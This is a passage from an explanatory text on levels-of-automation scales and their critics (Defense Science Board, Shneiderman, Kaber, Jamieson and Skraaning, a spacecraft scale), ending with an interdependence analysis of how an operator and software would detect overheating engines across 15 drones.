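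The 14 people in the analysis switched level faster with these indicators and reported a lower workload, but they did not find significantly more victims or complete the route significantly more often. The result for switching was only just significant, and Ruan and colleagues did not correct for having tested 12 measures. They also excluded a participant who never used the autonomous mode because she had "zero trust in any robot system". That was reasonable for a study of switching, but a designer cannot assume that every real operator will be willing to use the autonomous mode. If a system depends on operators to raise the level when they are overloaded, some may never do it, and others may be too busy to notice that they should.

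## Do level scales help designers?

Choosing a level for each task is worthwhile only if the levels describe something that matters to the design. A Defense Science Board task force doubted that they do, and its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), recommended that the Pentagon abandon "levels of autonomy" altogether. Other critics object that scales treat automation and human control as opposites, predict performance poorly, and overlook how people and software help each other.

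### Levels as milestones

The task force reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and concluded that levels were "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process". It objected mainly that levels draw attention to the computer and away from the work that the computer and the operator do together. The armed services had turned levels into development plans in which each milestone was a new computer function. A team could reach a milestone without working out how the operator would use the function or cope when it failed. The task force thought this led to brittle designs that needed extra staff to compensate.

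The task force also objected to assigning one level to a whole vehicle. In the same minute, a drone might hold its altitude without supervision, wait for the operator to approve an engine alert, and leave the operator to decide whether to turn back, so no single level describes all three. The task force said that Sheridan meant his levels to describe who was doing what at a given moment, and that planners misread them as stages of development.

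The task force proposed that designers examine a design from three angles instead of using levels. They would consider each person involved, because an alert that suits the vehicle operator may not show the mission commander which tasks are at risk. They would also consider each phase of the mission, since the best division of work can change between take-off and landing. Finally, they would look for hidden trade-offs, such as a fault detector that becomes more precise in familiar conditions but fails in unfamiliar ones.

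The five-step scale avoids some of these problems. Cook and Smallman knew of the report, and partly in response to such criticism, they described what both the person and the software do at each step. They also applied the scale to one task at a time, so their experts never had to assign a level to a whole aircraft. But the definitions still leave out much of the operator's work. At step 2, for example, the operator has to decide which alerts deserve attention, but the definition omits what information that requires. Cook and Smallman had to investigate this separately, in their interviews with Air Force trainers.

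The Defense Science Board based its advice on a review of existing studies and programmes. The review is good evidence that the services were misusing levels, but it cannot show that the programmes would have gone better without them.

### Automation and control as separate quantities

On the ten-level scale, the person loses control as automation increases. Shneiderman considers this trade-off unnecessary and puts automation and human control on separate axes. An airbag has high automation and low human control, because nobody could react in time to operate it. Playing the piano involves high control and little automation, and a mousetrap is low on both. A surgical robot can be high on both, since its automation helps the surgeon make more precise cuts. Shneiderman recommends combining high automation with high human control for complex, poorly understood tasks.

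He also warns against both too much automation and too much human control. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system that depended on a single sensor. Its designers believed the system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and pilots never learned to override it. Aircraft also have devices that stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the landing gear registers contact with the ground. Removing such a device would give pilots more control but make flying more dangerous.

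The earlier example of 100 out-of-range readings shows why the distinction is useful. The software did the same sorting at steps 3, 4 and 5, and only the operator's control changed. A design could also let the operator adjust the filter, look through the 88 readings it left out and restore any that seemed serious. The software would still do all the sorting, but the operator would have more control than at step 3. The five-step scale has no place for this design, so Shneiderman's objection still applies.

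Separate axes do not remove every conflict between human control and automation. If an alert takes effect after 30 seconds, the operator can no longer overrule it after 31. Adjusting the filter before a flight is a form of control, but it will not stop a particular drone from turning around. The axes also have no units, so two designers could place the same system at different points. Shneiderman's framework may help a designer think of useful controls, but it is not precise enough for a specification.

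### Can a scale predict performance?

Designers would have a strong reason to use levels if they could look up how well people perform at each one. David Kaber, an engineer at North Carolina State University, considered whether this is possible in the opening paper of a journal's special issue on levels of automation. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some criticisms Kaber noted, including that some levels should never be used, that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they address the wrong design question. Kaber accepted that such predictions had been unreliable, but wanted researchers to develop more detailed models rather than abandon levels.

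Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that more detail would not help if the underlying concept was wrong. Kaber had defended levels as handy and as the best researchers could offer designers for now. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model that predicts badly is not handy in safety-critical work, and that the lack of a replacement is not evidence for the model.

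They listed five experiments whose participants were not students. As automation increased, routine performance improved in one experiment, worsened in another and did not change overall in three. One of those three appears to be Cummings and Mitchell's experiment with simulated aircraft, in which only three people used each kind of support, and an experiment that small can easily miss a real difference. The list therefore shows that the predictions lack support in realistic settings, but not that they are false.

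Jamieson and Skraaning also describe two groups of practitioners who found levels unhelpful. Several airlines had written policies that ranked cockpit automation in a strict order of levels, but they dropped the levels after some experience because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately and in many combinations. In the oil industry, a technical group working on automated drilling discussed two level scales over five or six meetings. When its speaker asked the audience at a 2014 workshop whether anyone found the concept useful, nobody said yes. The airlines' experience is the stronger evidence because they had used levels in practice.

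The five-step scale avoids the airlines' problem by describing each task separately, but this makes prediction harder. Suppose designers choose a step for detecting and for assessing problems with the vehicle, its sensors, its surroundings and its mission. That makes eight choices with five options each, so the number of possible designs is

5⁸ = 390,625.

Experiments could test only a tiny fraction of these. Jamieson and Skraaning similarly think that dividing levels by stage or function could leave researchers describing one situation after another without finding any general rule.

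Wickens (2017) is more hopeful in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*. He argues that simplifying some parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others can address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. The experiments on whether more automation makes failures worse are too inconsistent to settle the dispute. Designers cannot yet reliably predict how moving engine alerts from step 3 to step 4 will affect performance.

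### What a scale is still good for

A scale that predicts poorly can still help describe choices. Cook and Smallman's five steps gave pilots and camera operators a shared vocabulary for discussing how to divide tasks. Scales also help researchers compare experiments. The 2014 meta-analysis could combine experiments on different tasks because its researchers could rank the systems. This kind of ranking also made possible the general prediction that Jamieson and Skraaning criticised.

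Recording a step on a level scale helps designers mainly by making them decide whether an unanswered alert waits, takes effect after a set time or takes effect at once. A requirement that "the operator monitors engine alerts" leaves this open, because it is compatible with every step from 2 to 5. The specification should include the step's full definition, because different organisations use labels such as "human supervised" for different arrangements.

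One criticism Kaber noted is that knowing who has the final say does not settle who is responsible. An operator with a veto has the final say on every alert, but it would be unfair to blame them for alerts they had no time to check.

Some scales do not show whether software or a person makes the decisions. Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani (2020), in *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems*, used three scales to rate three imaginary underwater vehicles. The first vehicle was fully autonomous, the second planned its own routes but left rescheduling to an operator, and a person controlled the third completely. None of the scales reliably captured these differences. One gave all three vehicles identical scores because it measured what a vehicle could do, regardless of whether software or a person was doing it. They did not test the ten-level scale, which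 would probably have separated the vehicles because its levels depend on who decides.

### New levels for spacecraft

Engineers are still writing new scales. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) presents six levels for satellites, modelled on those for cars and aircraft. Much of the scale concerns anomalies.

| Level | What the satellite does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Switches to a protective "safe mode" when it detects an anomaly, and leaves all analysis to people on the ground |
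| 1 | Keeps the ground informed about its condition and surroundings |
| 2 | Identifies faults, forecasts risks and proposes remedies, which people must approve |
| 3 | Carries out its remedies without approval, but needs approval for mission plans |
| 4 | Carries out its own mission plans and reports what it has done |
| 5 | Sets its own mission goals and limits, and reports on request |

Even at level 0 of the satellite scale, the satellite detects an anomaly and reacts without asking anyone. On the five-step scale, this would put detection at step 5 and assessment at step 1. The satellite scale also goes from approval at level 2 to independent action at level 3. It has no level at which people have a limited time to object, so a buyer who wanted such a veto would have to specify it separately.

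Baker and Phillips found that one list was not enough, so they wrote separate levels for ground stations and for military commanders who coordinate satellites with other forces. They also criticise an older drone scale for combining single aircraft and groups, because a vehicle can be important to a group without being highly autonomous itself.

They intend the levels for explaining satellites to lawmakers, officials and the public, and acknowledge that the scale "provides little help to designers or builders of autonomous systems". A lawmaker may only need to know whether a satellite can respond to faults without permission, but an engineer needs to know which faults it can respond to, how it will respond, and what people on the ground will see.

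### Interdependence analysis

The main alternative to levels assumes that people and machines usually depend on each other to do a task. Johnson and colleagues, in *Coactive Design* (2014), distinguish essential help from help that is merely useful. An operator on another continent cannot know an engine's temperature unless the aircraft transmits it, so that help is essential. If the operator knows that a sensor has been unreliable all week, telling the software would be useful but not essential. A scale that records only who detects a fault omits this second kind of help.

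Interdependence analysis is a way of finding both kinds. It has five steps:

1. Break the task into parts and list what each part requires, such as sensing, interpreting or deciding.
2. List the possible teams, with one party performing the task and the others supporting it, and then swap the roles.
3. Rate the performer on each requirement. Green means able to do it, yellow means not fully reliable, orange means unable to do it without help, and red means having no ability at all.
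4. Rate each supporter. Green means their help could make the work more efficient, yellow means it could make it more reliable, orange means it is essential, and red means they cannot help.
5. Choose which kinds of help to build in, and work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.

Observing means having the relevant information about the situation and the other party. Predicting means knowing the other party's future actions well enough to plan around them. Directing means being able to influence the other party through a command, a suggestion or a warning.

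Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Operators controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a link with a delay of at least half a second. One task was to pick up a hose. The team first recorded a successful grasp and replayed it automatically, but this often failed because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator had no chance to. The team then let the operator preview each movement, and later let the operator change, repeat or skip movements. In the five competition runs of this task, eight of the 50 recorded sequences still failed, but the team recovered every time.

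The operator moved the robot's joints one by one in only about 1% of arm commands, but three of the five runs would have failed without this option. A manual option can therefore be worth keeping even if operators seldom use it.

The team won the competition with 52 points out of 60, compared with 39 for the runner-up. This shows that the method can contribute to a very good system, but not how much of the success was due to the method rather than the team's skill. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method. Their operator also had only one robot to help, and someone with 15 drones would have much less time for each. Drake and colleagues have applied the analysis to a drone launched from a crewed aircraft, as part of a project that produced requirements and a conceptual design.

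### Detecting an overheating engine

The next table applies the method to detecting an overheating engine among 15 drones. The ratings are assumptions for software that compares each engine with a model of normal behaviour, and for an operator who can see the readings.

| What the task requires | Software performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Software supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
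| Checking every temperature continuously | Green | Red | Orange | Orange |
| Knowing what is normal in the current conditions | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Recognising a faulty sensor | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Green |

The software can check all 15 temperatures by itself, while an operator could not keep up. Both could misjudge what is normal. The software's model may not account for an unusually heavy load that the operator knows about, and the operator may forget the normal temperature for a particular stage of flight. An operator who remembers earlier problems may recognise a faulty sensor, and the software can save time by putting the related readings in one place.

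These ratings suggest that the software should detect overheating and that the operator should help it when conditions are unusual or sensor readings are doubtful. For that to work, the control station would have to meet the following requirements.

| | The operator must be able to | The software must be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | See the actual and expected temperatures, the recent trend and the readings that the filter left out | Receive the operator's corrections and register which alerts the operator has opened |
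| Predict | Know what triggers an alert and what will happen if nobody answers it | Estimate how soon the operator will respond |
| Direct | Correct the expected temperature, mark a sensor as faulty or restore a reading that the filter left out | Attract the operator's attention and ask for missing information, such as the load |

This method is based on the idea that computers can be teammates, which Shneiderman rejects. The disagreement need not affect the design much, because the operator could correct the expected temperature in an ordinary settings panel whether or not anyone thinks of the software as a teammate.

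A designer might place this task at step 3 of the five-step scale. The definition of that step includes both parties, but it requires only that one send an alert and the other answer yes or no.

Suppose the air is 10°C hotter than forecast and all 15 drones trigger false alarms. At step 3, dismissing them at ten seconds each would take the operator two and a half minutes, and 15 more might soon follow. With the controls in the table, the operator could correct the air temperature once for the whole fleet. But a mistaken correction could hide real overheating on every aircraft, so the display should keep the correction visible and prompt the operator to renew it after a while.

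According to the analysis, the operator also needs to see the readings that the filter left out. In the example of 100 readings, these included a serious fault. But an operator with 15 drones may rarely have time to look at them.

The analysis does not determine what happens when the operator and the software disagree. For example, the operator might mark a temperature sensor as faulty while the software still concludes that the engine is failing, because the oil pressure is also dropping. It also does not determine what the software will do if the operator never answers. The requirements table includes knowing this, but someone has to decide it first, and the five steps set out the main options.

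A designer could therefore do the interdependence analysis before choosing a step on the scale, since the analysis may change the choice. If it shows that the operator will have no evidence that could contradict an engine alert, requiring approval would delay the response without providing a real check. The designer would then have to supply that evidence or let the alert take effect without approval.
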